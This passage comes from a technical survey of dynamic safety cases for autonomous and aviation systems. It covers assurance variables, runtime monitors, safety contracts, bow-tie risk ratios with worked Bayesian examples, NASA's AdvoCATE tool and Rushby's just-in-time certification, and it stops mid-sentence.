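Habli lists four attributes that a safety case needs for this. Continuity means safety depends on how people operate the system, so the work of arguing for safety continues after approval. Proactivity means looking for precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as for faults and failures. Computability means engineers can assess current confidence from operational data. Habli suggests in the slides, with a question mark, that this needs a high degree of automation and formality. Updatability means the argument can start out incomplete, because the system is still evolving, as long as it is well formed and its gaps appear as open tasks.

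Updatability is the hardest of these to reconcile with normal certification, in which assessors expect finished documents. An open task such as "confirm that the markings at the new airport are readable" could look like missing evidence. An authority could still approve the system but limit its use until the task is complete, much as British defence projects already go ahead with caveats.

### What the software needs to know

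The paper's example comes from aviation, and one of the rules in Habli's slides concerns traffic density. Suppose an unmanned aircraft surveys a stretch of coast where few other aircraft fly. The claim in its safety case is that the risk of a mid-air collision is acceptably low. One branch of the argument is that the aircraft will rarely come near another, assuming fewer than five others are in the area. Another branch is that the remote pilot will see and avoid any that do come near.

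Software needs five elements to update this argument automatically, including "assurance variables", measurable quantities that stand for known sources of uncertainty in the argument.

| Element | What it does | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument with metadata | Sets out the claims and evidence, with labels that software can search | The claim "encounters are rare" has a label naming the collision hazard |
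| Confidence structure | Models how confidence in each claim depends on what lies beneath it | Confidence in the pilot's ability to avoid traffic depends on radar tests and simulator trials |
| Assurance variables | Stand for sources of uncertainty | The number of other aircraft in the area |
| Monitors | Turn the variables into a number or a category over a set period | The highest count in each five minutes |
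| Update rules | Link a condition to a change in the argument or a task for a person | If the count reaches five, remove the branch that assumes fewer |

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) criticises the foundational research on dynamic safety cases for not describing how to define monitors, collect the data, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. The criticism is fair about the monitors and the data but a little harsh about the rest, since the update rules do link readings to the argument, although the two example rules do not amount to a method.

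### Identify: finding the doubts worth measuring

The proposal's four steps form a loop. In the first, engineers search the safety argument for assurance deficits, which are known sources of uncertainty that weaken confidence in the argument. They match each deficit with one or more assurance variables, which gives them a list of things to measure, each linked to part of the argument. They repeat the step whenever the system or its surroundings change, because a revised argument has new deficits.

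Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) provide a method for this step in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. They observe that engineers often monitor whatever data is available, or rely on judgement alone. They propose that engineers instead go through the GSN diagram box by box before the system enters service and ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each one. Each answer becomes a "challenge", a claim that would undermine the box if it were true. The engineers also write down the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, then decide what to monitor, how to measure it and what result should trigger a review.

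The proposal's example is the part of a self-driving vehicle that detects objects. In the safety case, test results and the way engineers designed and developed this part support the claim that it meets a particular safety requirement. The table lists some of the challenges and the monitoring they lead to.

| Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on the road does not meet the requirement | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | The rate exceeds the test result by 10 per cent |
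| The surroundings differ from those the developers predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range in the tests |
| The vehicle no longer matches the test platform | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notice of a modification |
| The camera is out of calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| The software is not the version that the developers assessed | The version running on the vehicle | An unapproved version |

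The 10 per cent trigger is an early warning. In this example, the vehicle did comfortably better in testing than required, so a slightly higher rate of misses still meets the requirement. But the higher rate suggests that the tests, which the safety case relies on, were a poor predictor of performance on the road. Counting the misses may be difficult, because a detector that misses a pedestrian leaves no record of it. Somebody has to find the miss another way, perhaps with a second sensor or by reviewing recordings.

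An assurance variable can also be a poor proxy for its deficit. A camera knocked out of line last week would pass the six-month check. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include a separate monitor for drift in the camera's images, which could catch this. Some deficits, such as doubt about whether the development process was rigorous enough, have no such direct measure. Engineers can count the software errors found in operation, but a low count might only mean that nobody has found the errors yet.

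### Monitor: comparing operation with the design's assumptions

In the second step, engineers collect data on the variables they have chosen. Habli's slides list four sources: maintenance records, operational data, incident reports and data from the organisation's safety management. The engineers turn the data into safety indicators, which can be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as runway excursions. A leading indicator tracks something that tends to precede them, such as how far taxiing aircraft stray from the centreline. Leading indicators are more useful when accidents are rare, but only if what they track does precede accidents, which engineers may have to assume.

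The period over which failures are counted also matters. According to its tests, the brake in the earlier example should fail once in 100,000 landings, but it actually fails three times as often. A fleet that makes 50,000 landings every three months would typically have one or two brake failures in that time. The tests predict one every six months, but it would be easy to put the difference down to bad luck. Over a year, the fleet would have about six failures against a predicted two. If the tests were right, the chance of six or more would be less than 2 per cent.

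A "safety contract" is one way to specify in advance how large a mismatch the argument can tolerate. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) describes a contract as a guarantee plus the assumptions it depends on, and calls it a safety contract if engineers can trace the guaranteed property to a hazard. One example guarantees that a software task takes at most 10 milliseconds, assuming a particular compiler and microcontroller and no interruptions.

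In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat use contracts to check hardware failure rates, which designers often take from handbooks. Their example hazard is an automated guided vehicle that stops detecting obstacles. Their fault tree puts the probability of this at 7.36 in 100 million, and the limit is 10 in 100 million. They use the gap to calculate how much each component's failure rate can rise before the hazard's probability reaches the limit. The control system's assumed failure rate is 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour, and it can rise to 3.41 × 10⁻¹², about 8.5 times as high.

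The contract records both rates and assumptions, such as that the vehicle operates in surroundings similar to those assumed in the original estimate. It also refers to the fault tree and the part of the safety argument that relies on the rates. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, engineers have to reassess the fault tree and revisit that part of the argument.

Monitoring can hardly confirm such a low rate, though. At the maximum allowed rate, the control system would fail once in about 33 million years of operation. A thousand vehicles could run for a century without a failure, and their record would provide almost no evidence about whether the rate was within its limit. But a single failure in that time would break the contract. The technique is more informative for components that fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

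Another difficulty is that Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate each component's maximum while holding the others at their assumed rates. If two components get worse together, each can stay below its maximum while the vehicle exceeds the overall limit. Engineers would therefore need to recalculate the fault tree using all the observed rates, even when every component was within its maximum.

### Analyse: turning readings into confidence

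In the third step, engineers or software check whether each deficit has passed its threshold, then update confidence in the claims it affects and in the higher-level claims those support. This is meant to give a current level of confidence for each affected claim, which Kelly and McDermid's crosses could not show.

This is difficult because the claims are connected. Suppose a top claim requires ten smaller claims to be true, and engineers are 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all depend on the same test rig, the chance is 95 per cent. It could be as low as 50 per cent if no two are ever false at once. The GSN diagram looks the same in all three cases, so the confidence structure needs information that most safety arguments do not contain.

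Habli's slides suggest Bayesian reasoning, which revises a probability as evidence arrives, but again with a question mark. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) still lists ongoing confidence in the assurance measures among the open challenges for dynamic assurance. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) takes up the 2015 aim of computing confidence during operation, using a logic that represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief.

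Even a sound calculation could mislead if its inputs were poor. If engineers started with too much confidence in the brake tests, a few months of data might barely change the result. A precise figure could then reassure people more than the original test report did, without giving them better grounds for confidence.

### Respond: changing the argument, the system or both

The last step uses the updated confidence to change the system, the safety case or both. According to Jaradat, the right response depends on how the new data affects confidence, which responses engineers have already planned, how much automation they have and how urgently they need to alert somebody.

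The first of the two rules in Habli's slides applies when traffic density reaches or exceeds its assumed limit. The software then deletes every part of the argument that depends on the assumption. In the hypothetical coastal survey, if a fifth aircraft arrived, the software would delete the claim that encounters are rare and whatever supported it, but keep the claim that the remote pilot can see and avoid other traffic.

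If either of the two branches was sufficient by itself, the top claim still holds, but with less support. If the argument needed both, the top claim no longer has adequate support and the aircraft should leave the area. The rule deletes the branch in both cases, which could make the safety case look better than it is, because an engineer who opened the diagram afterwards would see a tidy argument with no sign of the missing branch. The software should at least leave an open task where the branch used to be. It would also need a rule for restoring the branch when the traffic clears.

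Editing the argument does not make the aircraft safer. One of Habli's slides captions a GSN diagram "This is not a safety case", referring to a 2007 paper he wrote with Tim Kelly on the difference between a safety case and its depiction. The aircraft needs its own response, such as flying to a quieter area or landing. In *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases for safety-critical systems, software evaluates the dynamic parts of the case and reports whether they are still valid, but it must not take control of the system. The system can use the result to return to a safe state.

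The other rule applies when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. The software finds each item of evidence that the claim depends on and gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect it. After a year of brake failures, for example, an engineer would have to look again at the test report, even though the backup brake had worked every time.

This rule is more cautious than automatic deletion because a person decides what to do with the argument. But if engineers applied it to a claim near the top of a large safety case, it could mark hundreds of documents as urgent at once. The brake tests could also have been faultless and the extra failures due to a change in how pilots land, so the engineer has to look beyond the documents the software lists. The system also keeps running while the engineer investigates, unless another rule restricts it.

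In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's proposal, engineers respond to a trigger by first assessing its impact. Too many missed pedestrians could mean that the tests were flawed, that the surroundings have changed or that somebody set the trigger wrongly. The problem could affect the whole fleet or only the vehicles in one region. The engineers then either write a rebuttal or act. A rebuttal might argue that the vehicle's other sensors still detect the pedestrians, and the engineers can add it to the safety argument for others to check. If they have no rebuttal, they might reduce the vehicle's speed, keep it out of certain places or ground the fleet. They also update the safety case to state any temporary limits explicitly at the top.

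Rebuttals are necessary because some triggers will be false alarms. They could also lead to practical drift, since a team could explain away one trigger after another, each time with a plausible reason. It therefore matters who writes them, which may be unclear for a self-driving vehicle. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that the responsible organisations could include fleet owners, independent garages and manufacturers, and that private owners may also play a part.

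### Whether accidents are total surprises

The most basic objection is that engineers cannot monitor a source of uncertainty that nobody has thought of. Habli replies that, according to almost all theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises. The information was there, but it was hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority.

The Nimrod fire, which killed all 14 people on board, fits this description, given the earlier duct rupture and the history of fuel leaks. But more monitoring might not have helped, because the ministry's team already knew of the fire hazard and had rated it "Tolerable". The team might well have left it off a list of things to monitor.

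Accident reports can make Habli's claim look stronger than it is. Investigators know what went wrong and can search backwards for signs of it, which they will often find in a complicated system. An operator has to recognise those signs before the accident, among many others that no accident follows. If 200 monitors each gave one false alarm every 100 months, there would be about 24 false alarms a year. The proposal could make information easier to find and analyse, but this many false alarms would make people more likely to give a real warning low priority.

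Engineers can detect some problems without having predicted them. If they check whether camera images resemble those in the tests, as in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, they might notice something unusual before anyone knows why it matters. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* also distinguishes monitors for unknown unknowns from monitors for uncertainties that engineers have already identified. But someone still has to choose what to compare, and an image with ordinary light levels, surfaces and colours could still contain a shadow that sends the taxiing aircraft off course.

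Habli's claim seems reasonable for systems with a long record, where similar faults have occurred before. A new kind of system may have little record to search, so an early accident could be the first clear sign of a problem.

### Who chooses what to monitor

Operators cannot monitor everything, so someone has to decide which deficits matter most. Habli raises the question of how to do this in his slides but does not answer it. Jaradat and Punnekkat rank components by how much more likely the hazard becomes if each one has definitely failed. Engineers then revise the list, for instance by dropping a component whose failure rate is stable or adding one that worries them. This gives the choice a numerical basis, but the method can rank only what is already in the fault tree.

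*ACCESS* leaves practitioners to choose which parts of the assurance case become dynamic. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method produces a more complete list because it covers every box, including assumptions. In the taxiing example, engineers would have to ask what could defeat A1, the false assumption that controller faults and unreadable markings are the only credible causes. A report of an aircraft straying for any other reason would defeat it. Engineers could monitor for such reports without having thought of locked brakes, but they would learn about the brakes only after an aircraft had strayed.

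Under any of these methods, the developer or operator will probably choose what to monitor. They know the system best, but they also wrote the argument, so they are likely to miss the same things again. They may also prefer indicators that are easy to collect or unlikely to force them to stop operating. An independent assessor should therefore examine the list of monitors along with the argument. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table makes this easier because the assessor can ask why a particular box has no monitor. The people who operate and maintain the system should also have a say. The Nimrod's engineers and crews, for instance, would have been good people to ask about leaking fuel and hot ducts.

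## Turning operating data into revised risk estimates

An operator with a well-chosen list of monitors still needs to know how much a bad reading matters. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to use indicators to look for violations of the claims in a safety case, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. But a violated claim might raise the chance of an accident by 1 per cent or by a factor of ten. To estimate the change, Denney and Pai propose in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* recomputing the probability of the accident from operating data and comparing it with the probability that the authority approved.

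### Bow-tie models

The calculation needs a model of how the accident could happen. Denney and Pai use a bow-tie diagram, with possible causes ("threats") on the left, the resulting loss of control (the "top event") in the middle and the harm that could follow (the "consequences") on the right. Safety measures, called barriers, are drawn on the lines between them. Prevention barriers make the top event less likely, and recovery barriers prevent or limit harm after the top event.

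| Part of the bow tie | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|
| Threats | The controller steers away from the centreline; the sensors cannot see the markings |
| Prevention barriers | Runtime monitoring; controller failover; redundancy; perception failover, which disengages the neural network |
| Top event | The aircraft exceeds its permitted offset from the centreline |
| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking |
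| Consequence | The aircraft runs off the side of the runway |

*Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes how NASA engineers used bow ties in a safety case for test flights of several small drones. The drones flew beyond their pilots' sight, over sparsely populated land. The top event was a drone coming too close to a crewed aircraft, and the consequence was a mid-air collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the safety case and approved the flights.

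A real operation needs many overlapping bow tie diagrams. In the drone case, a crewed aircraft entering the test area was the top event in one diagram and a threat in another. The engineers therefore kept a single model, the "safety architecture", and drew each bow tie as a view of it, so that correcting a barrier once would update every diagram that included it.

In the 2024 paper, a barrier's "integrity" is the probability that it works when needed. The drone paper uses the same word for the likelihood that a barrier is compromised, so a higher number there means higher risk. To estimate the risk, software works from left to right. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the probability that the barriers in its way fail, then combines the branches, counting an event only once if two threats occur together.

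### Measures, metrics and indicators

A measure is something engineers can observe directly, such as an aircraft's distance from the centreline. A metric is a number they calculate from measures, such as how many times that distance exceeded a limit. An indicator is a metric with a threshold and an exposure, the amount of operation over which they count.

The simplest indicator comes directly from the target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of harm per unit of operation, but it gives very poor warning. If the target is one excursion per million taxi operations, the indicator is "no more than one excursion in a million taxi operations". The operator would have to wait for a million operations to apply it. Even then, a system that exactly met the target would have two or more excursions about 26 per cent of the time, and a system with three times the permitted rate would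 pass about 20 per cent of the time.

Data on leading indicators, which come earlier in the chain, accumulate faster. For an aircraft that lands itself, Denney and colleagues' 2023 slides include counts of short landings per 10,000 landings and of navigation estimate failures in every ten seconds of the descent. A single flight therefore provides almost no information about the rate of short landings but quite a lot about navigation.

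Denney and Pai call the measures, metrics and indicators, together with their links to the safety case, the "safety measurement basis". An indicator can attach to a claim or an assumption in the argument, to a requirement, to an item of evidence, or to an event or barrier in the bow tie. Denney and Pai use two mappings to define how the argument and the measurements should match: F extracts the indicators from an argument, and G builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. Applying G and then F must return the same indicators, so that the argument leaves out nothing measurable. Applying F and then G may return less than the original argument, because some of the reasoning in a safety case has no number attached.

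The skeleton argument follows the bow tie backwards. Its first claim is that excursions are rare enough because their causes are rare enough. Its second is that those causes are under control because the barriers work and the threats occur no more often than the engineers assumed. The definition does not yet cover changes to the bow tie itself, such as replacing a barrier.

### The taxiing aircraft, step by step

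Suppose engineers test perception failover 32 times before approval, in the conditions of the taxiing example, and it fails 8 times. The obvious estimate of its integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. To show how uncertain this estimate is, Denney and Pai use a beta distribution, a curve that gives a weight to every possible integrity value from 0 to 1. They write it as Beta(24, 8), for the 24 successes and 8 failures.

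The spread of the curve follows from its first two averages. With s successes and f failures in t tests, the mean of the integrity is s/t and the mean of its square is s(s + 1)/(t(t + 1)). The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

s(s + 1)/(t(t + 1)) − s²/t² = sf/(t²(t + 1))

For the 32 tests, the variance is 0.5682 − 0.5625, or about 0.0057. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.075, so the true integrity could easily be 0.68 or 0.82.

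After approval, the operator lets the neural network stay engaged longer when the aircraft strays. Over the next ten taxi operations in these conditions, staff record four failures of the barrier. They must still count failures against the original requirement, because some would not be counted under the relaxed one.

Bayes' theorem gives the revised curve by multiplying the old one by the probability of the new results. For a beta distribution and pass-or-fail results, this means adding the new counts of successes and failures to the distribution's two parameters. Six more successes and four more failures turn Beta(24, 8) into Beta(30, 12), which has a mean of 30/42, or 0.714, and a variance of 0.0047.

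The same data raise the estimate for one of the threats, obscured markings. The engineers had assumed that markings would be obscured in 5 per cent of operations, expressed as Beta(10, 190). Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been obscured the four times the barrier failed. Four occurrences in ten operations give Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.7 per cent.

Software then recalculates the bow tie with both new values. The probability that the markings are obscured and the barrier fails rises by 52 per cent, from 0.0125 (0.05 × 0.25) to 0.019. The probability of an excursion rises by 49 per cent, because it also includes controller faults, for which the estimate has not changed.

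| | At approval | Perception failover relaxed | Emergency braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Probability of obscured markings | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Probability of an excursion | 1.5998 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.386 × 10⁻⁵ | About 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk category | 4D (Low) | 4D (Low) | 4C (Medium) |
| Ratio to the approved probability | 1 | 1.49 | About 15 |

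The last row is the risk ratio, which is an event's current probability divided by its approved probability. The risk category combines a number for severity with a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable). In the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022), which Denney and Pai cite for these categories, severity 4 is "Minor", which for passengers means discomfort or minor injuries to at most a tenth of those on board. That is plausible for an aircraft leaving the runway at 25 knots.

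Each letter covers a range of probabilities, so the risk can rise by half without changing category. An operator who looked only at the category would conclude that relaxing perception failover was acceptable, and might then relax emergency braking. The risk ratio gives an earlier sign of practical drift, the unnoticed loss of safety margin. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a trend line to a series of these ratios. The slope of the line would show how fast the risk was changing.

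### Checking the numbers

The 2024 paper gives the final risk ratio as about 10, which is the increase since the previous step. The paper defines the ratio relative to the approved baseline, so it should be 15 (2.4 × 10⁻⁴ divided by 1.5998 × 10⁻⁵). The difference matters because practical drift happens in small steps. An operator who compared each change only with the last one could approve a series of modest increases without noticing the total.

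The baseline does not fit the target of one excursion per million operations either. It is 16 times as high, partly because it applies only to one set of conditions. Denney and Pai suggest that if a tenth of all taxi operations take place in those conditions, the indicator for them can be one excursion in 100,000. The baseline is 1.6 in 100,000, so it would still miss the target even if no aircraft left the runway in any other conditions. Denney and Pai assume that the baseline meets the target, but their example works only with a looser target, somewhere between 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

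Denney and Pai also derive an indicator for perception failover. They look for results showing that the barrier is at least as good as it was in the tests, and to be cautious they use a range that starts at 0.8254, one standard deviation above the mean. They then set the threshold at eight successes in ten, but that success rate of 0.80 is just below the range, so the threshold should be nine. Neither threshold would be much use with only ten operations, because a barrier whose integrity was still exactly 0.75 would fall short of eight successes about 47 per cent of the time, and of nine about 76 per cent of the time.

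A more important problem is what counts as a success. The calculation for the barrier assumes that the aircraft needed it in all ten operations, while the calculation for the markings assumes that they were obscured in only four. If the aircraft needed the barrier four times, it failed every time and its integrity should fall to 24/36, or 0.667. If the aircraft needed it ten times, the markings were obscured ten times and their probability should rise to 20/210, or 9.5 per cent. Working back from the published figures, the risk ratio would be about 1.7 with four demands and 2.1 with ten, instead of 1.49. The mistake would be easy to repeat in practice, because the paper's metric for successes is operations minus failures, which counts a success for every operation in which the barrier wasn't needed.

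The ratio of 1.49 comes mainly from the increase in obscured markings, although the paper presents it as a result of relaxing the barrier. The estimated probability of obscured markings rose by a third, while the barrier's probability of failure rose by only a seventh. If the operator restored the original limit and the barrier returned to 0.75, the estimated risk would still be about 30 per cent above the baseline. Denney and Pai do distinguish practical drift from drift in the environment, and they note that environmental drift shows up in the threat probabilities. An operator should therefore look at the separate estimates before deciding what to fix.

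These problems do not undermine the method, since the paper's numbers are only illustrative. But a manager who saw only the final ratio could not have found them, because finding them required the intermediate figures.

### How confidence passes up the argument

A revised estimate also has to reach the people who rely on the safety argument. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues do this with traffic-light colours. Green means very high or full confidence, red means very little or none, and orange means uncertain. Engineers attach a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Software colours the evidence according to the data, then works upward, colouring each claim according to those beneath it.

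The slides give two versions of the rules for a claim that needs all of its sub-claims.

| Sub-claims | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| All green | Green | Green |
| Some orange, none red | Orange | Orange |
| Some red, none green | Red | Red |
| Some red, some green | Red | No colour given |

Suppose that, in the small argument for the taxiing aircraft, the claim about controller faults is green and the claim about worn markings has turned red. The strict rule makes the top claim red. The permissive rule does not, because it turns a claim red only if none of its sub-claims is green. The slides do not specify which color the top claim takes instead, though orange is the natural guess.

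The strict rule is right if the top claim needs both supporting claims, because confidence in the controller cannot make up for an aircraft that cannot follow worn markings. The permissive rule would be more convenient, since a single broken sensor feed would not turn the whole safety case red, but it could make the top claim look merely doubtful when something it depends on has no support. An engineer who wants to allow for redundancy would do better to show it in the argument as separate branches that can each support the claim alone.

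Using colours also loses a lot of information. One orange sub-claim has the same effect as twenty, and ten green sub-claims make the parent green even if the small doubts about each add up to a large doubt. The slides call the rules simple and list alternatives, including subjective logic.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* divides the opinion about each claim in a safety argument into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its example, a vehicle's camera system found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. During simulated driving, software checks the camera images ten at a time. If all ten pass, belief rises slightly, but if some fail, the software immediately moves part of the belief to disbelief.

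The method is not Bayesian because its designers wanted a violation to have a prompt effect, and adding ten bad results to more than 2,000 old ones would hardly change the average. That seems sensible for a warning, although the resulting number is no longer a probability in the ordinary sense. The threshold is also a problem, because an image passes if the system misses fewer than half of the nearby cones. A system that missed 40 per cent of them in every image would gradually strengthen a claim that rests on finding 96 per cent. The simulator also supplies the position of every cone, which a real vehicle would not have.

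### Updates during and between missions

Denney and colleagues separate updates into an inner loop, which runs during a mission, and an outer loop, which runs between missions. While the aircraft taxis, software forecasts the probability that it will exceed its permitted offset, checks whether the camera images look unfamiliar, and can trigger a response such as stopping. Between missions, engineers use results from many operations, perhaps across a whole fleet, to revise the probabilities in the bow tie, as in the calculation with Beta(24, 8). They need many operations because one trip along the runway provides very little evidence of how often a barrier fails, but the response to an aircraft veering towards the grass has to come during the trip itself.

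For the outer loop, the slides also offer a simpler rule than Bayes' theorem. Suppose that engineers saw an event 10 times in 200 missions. In the next 100 missions they would expect to see it 5 times, and if they see it 5 times or fewer they leave the estimate alone. If they see it 9 times, they recalculate the probability as 19/300, or 6.3 per cent. (The formula on the slide uses the expected number where it should presumably use the observed one. As written, it always returns the old probability.)

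The rule is easy to apply, but bad periods raise the estimate and good periods never lower it, so over the years chance alone would push it upward. This bias is cautious, but it could look like practical drift in a system that had not changed.

The slides then compare the new probability of the accident with the target. If the probability has risen but is still below the target, the operator can improve the barriers or accept the risk. If it is above the target, the usual advice is to stop operating, reassess the risk and add barriers or redesign the system.

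If excursions become more common while every threat and barrier performs as expected, then according to the slides the design is incomplete, because the bow tie must be missing something. It would take several excursions to show this, however, and a fleet that meets a target of one in a million will not have several for a very long time.

### The AdvoCATE tool

Denney and Pai have built much of this into AdvoCATE, a program developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. It began as a tool for writing safety cases. Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2018) reports that it can assemble arguments automatically, fill in standard patterns and check the result, and that its developers have used it on real drone projects. The Assured Autonomy website, which belongs to a research programme funded by the American defence agency DARPA, also lists hazard identification, bow ties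 and tracing links between documents among AdvoCATE's features.

The extension to systems in operation is newer, and Denney and Pai call the version in the 2024 paper preliminary. It imports data from simulations or sensors while they run and recalculates the indicators. A table shows each indicator in green or red beside the claim, event or barrier it belongs to, and a dashboard ranks hazards by risk and barriers by integrity. NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* lists this dashboard among the centre's projects. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues propose connecting an assurance case to the software that controls a remote vehicle.

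In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney said that the tool's developers had no personal experience of evaluating a safety case and needed insight from decision makers. An evaluator would probably want to see more than a red or green cell, starting with the number of observations it is based on.

### What the data cannot support

The taxiing example used only 32 tests and ten taxi operations. If the barrier's integrity had stayed at exactly 0.75, four or more failures in ten operations would still happen about 22 per cent of the time. The estimate fell from 0.75 to 0.714, which is only about half a standard deviation. AdvoCATE's output does not show this uncertainty, because the prototype passes only the mean of each distribution through the bow tie. Denney and Pai plan to pass the whole distribution through, so that the final estimate has a range. Until then,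 the four digits of 2.386 × 10⁻⁵ suggest far more precision than the data can support.

Very reliable barriers cause a different problem. If perception failover had passed all 32 tests, the method would start with 32 successes and no failures, giving a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. The engineers would appear certain that the barrier never fails. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as the subjective logic method in effect does, which gives a mean of 33/34, or 0.97. But for a barrier that has to work 99.999 per cent of the time, the imaginary failure would outweigh the real evidence for years.

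The calculation also assumes that the barrier's integrity is fixed, and that the tests and the taxi operations both sample it. But in the example the operator has just changed the barrier. The 32 tests were run on the old version, so pooling them with the new results makes the deterioration look smaller than it may be. The barrier worked in 60 per cent of the new operations, yet the revised estimate is 71 per cent. With ten times as many tests and the same proportion of failures, the estimate would be almost 75 per cent, so more testing before approval makes this method slower to detect a change in the system.

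Adding up counts makes sense only if the results are independent. Engineers might learn little more from ten taxi operations on the same wet evening, on the same runway with the same worn paint, than from one or two. Successive camera images are even more alike, yet the subjective logic method assumes that its groups of ten are independent of each other. Its designers plan to relax that assumption.

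Tests can also be unrepresentative. Test crews might, for instance, have chosen the runways with the clearest markings or watched the aircraft more closely than a busy airline would. Denney and Pai accept that their model is reasonable only if the safety case shows that testing resembled real operation, and they say engineers should check this again as data accumulate.

Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt any calculation about very rare events, and they see the risk ratio as a step towards answering this doubt. The effect of emergency braking appears in both the old estimate and the new one, so if the engineers have misjudged it, the error largely cancels out of the ratio. This is a good reason to trust the ratio of 1.49 more than either of the probabilities behind it. However, errors in the numbers that changed, which are based on ten operations, still affect the ratio.

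### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference deals more thoroughly with the problem of rare events. Choosing a beta distribution means taking an exact view of how likely every possible failure rate is, including rates the engineers have never considered. With the conservative method, engineers need only state beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most one in 10 million". Many distributions fit that statement, and the calculation uses whichever one leads to the least favourable conclusion.

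Suppose that the engineers say this about runway excursions and the target is one in a million. The least favourable distribution puts 90 per cent of the weight exactly at one in 10 million and the other 10 per cent just above one in a million. After n taxi operations without an excursion, their confidence that the system meets its target is approximately

0.9e^(−n/10,000,000) / (0.9e^(−n/10,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/1,000,000))

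The engineers' confidence rises from 90 per cent to 90.1 per cent after 10,000 uneventful operations, and to about 96 per cent after a million. If they had started by saying only that they were 90 per cent sure of meeting the target itself, no number of uneventful operations would have raised their confidence, because the data could not distinguish a rate just below the target from one just above it.

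*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving vehicles and finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, even though the method may seem too harsh for that. A 2024 study, cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), extends the method to tests that may be correlated. Denney and Pai also mention the method but have not yet explored how to use it in their framework.

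*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) presents a newer version that deals with evidence from before a change. It considers self-driving vehicles that move to a new area, where their old record may no longer fully apply. Weather statistics, routes and traffic data might suggest that the new area has fewer dangerous combinations of conditions. The method combines the record from the old area with weighted evidence from the new one, so the operator needs less new driving to support a claim. The taxiing example needs something similar, because the 32 tests of the original barrier still provide some evidence after the operator relaxes it, but less than 32 tests of the barrier now in use would.

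## Runtime certification: checking an argument's assumptions while the system runs

Software can check some of an argument's assumptions during a single operation, whereas revising risk estimates requires data from many operations. In 2007 and 2008, several years before the dynamic safety case, Rushby proposed making such checks part of certification. He had noticed that developers were making more and more design decisions after the certification authority had approved the system.

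### Just-in-time certification

In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) discusses aircraft computers that run many functions on shared hardware. A configuration file sets how the functions share memory and processing time and which of them can exchange messages. Such a file could be 50,000 lines long, and a mistake in it could disable several functions at once. Engineers could certify the program that sets up the configuration as they would any other program, but testing it is difficult because there are so many possible configurations.

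If there were only one configuration, certifiers would check it directly against the requirements. Rushby proposed automating this check and running it when the aircraft loads its configuration, so that it has to cover only the one about to be used. He called this "just-in-time certification".

Rushby also applied the idea to behaviour. Suppose an unimportant program uses an important resource and must follow a protocol to avoid corrupting it. Engineers could prove before approval that the program always follows the protocol, or they could use a description of the protocol to generate a monitor that blocks any request that breaks it. Rushby argues that anyone who trusts the mathematical tools behind the proof should also trust the very similar tools that generate the monitor.

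Only automated calculations can move to runtime in this way, not human judgements. Rushby also wanted components to publish models of their behaviour and needs, an idea related to later certificates that software evaluates at runtime. Before approval, engineers would still have to show that each model matches its component, that the models are consistent with each other, and that together they satisfy the safety claims.

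### Turning doubts into assumptions

The 2008 paper proposes that monitors check properties taken from the assurance case. This works best if the case records doubts in a form that software can test.

Some supporters of assurance cases preferred a six-element model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. For the taxiing aircraft, the claim might be that the aircraft stays close enough to the centreline, and the grounds would be the results of taxi trials. The warrant is the reasoning that connects them, such as the principle that good performance in trials predicts good performance in service. Backing supports the warrant, perhaps with evidence that the trials resembled normal operation. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal gives exceptions, such as strong crosswinds.

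Rushby thinks this model suits ethics or aesthetics, where reasonable people can disagree even if they agree on the facts. Doubts in certification are usually about facts that nobody knows yet. A word like "presumably" is also useless to software that checks proofs. He would therefore express each doubt as an explicit assumption, so that the case has the form

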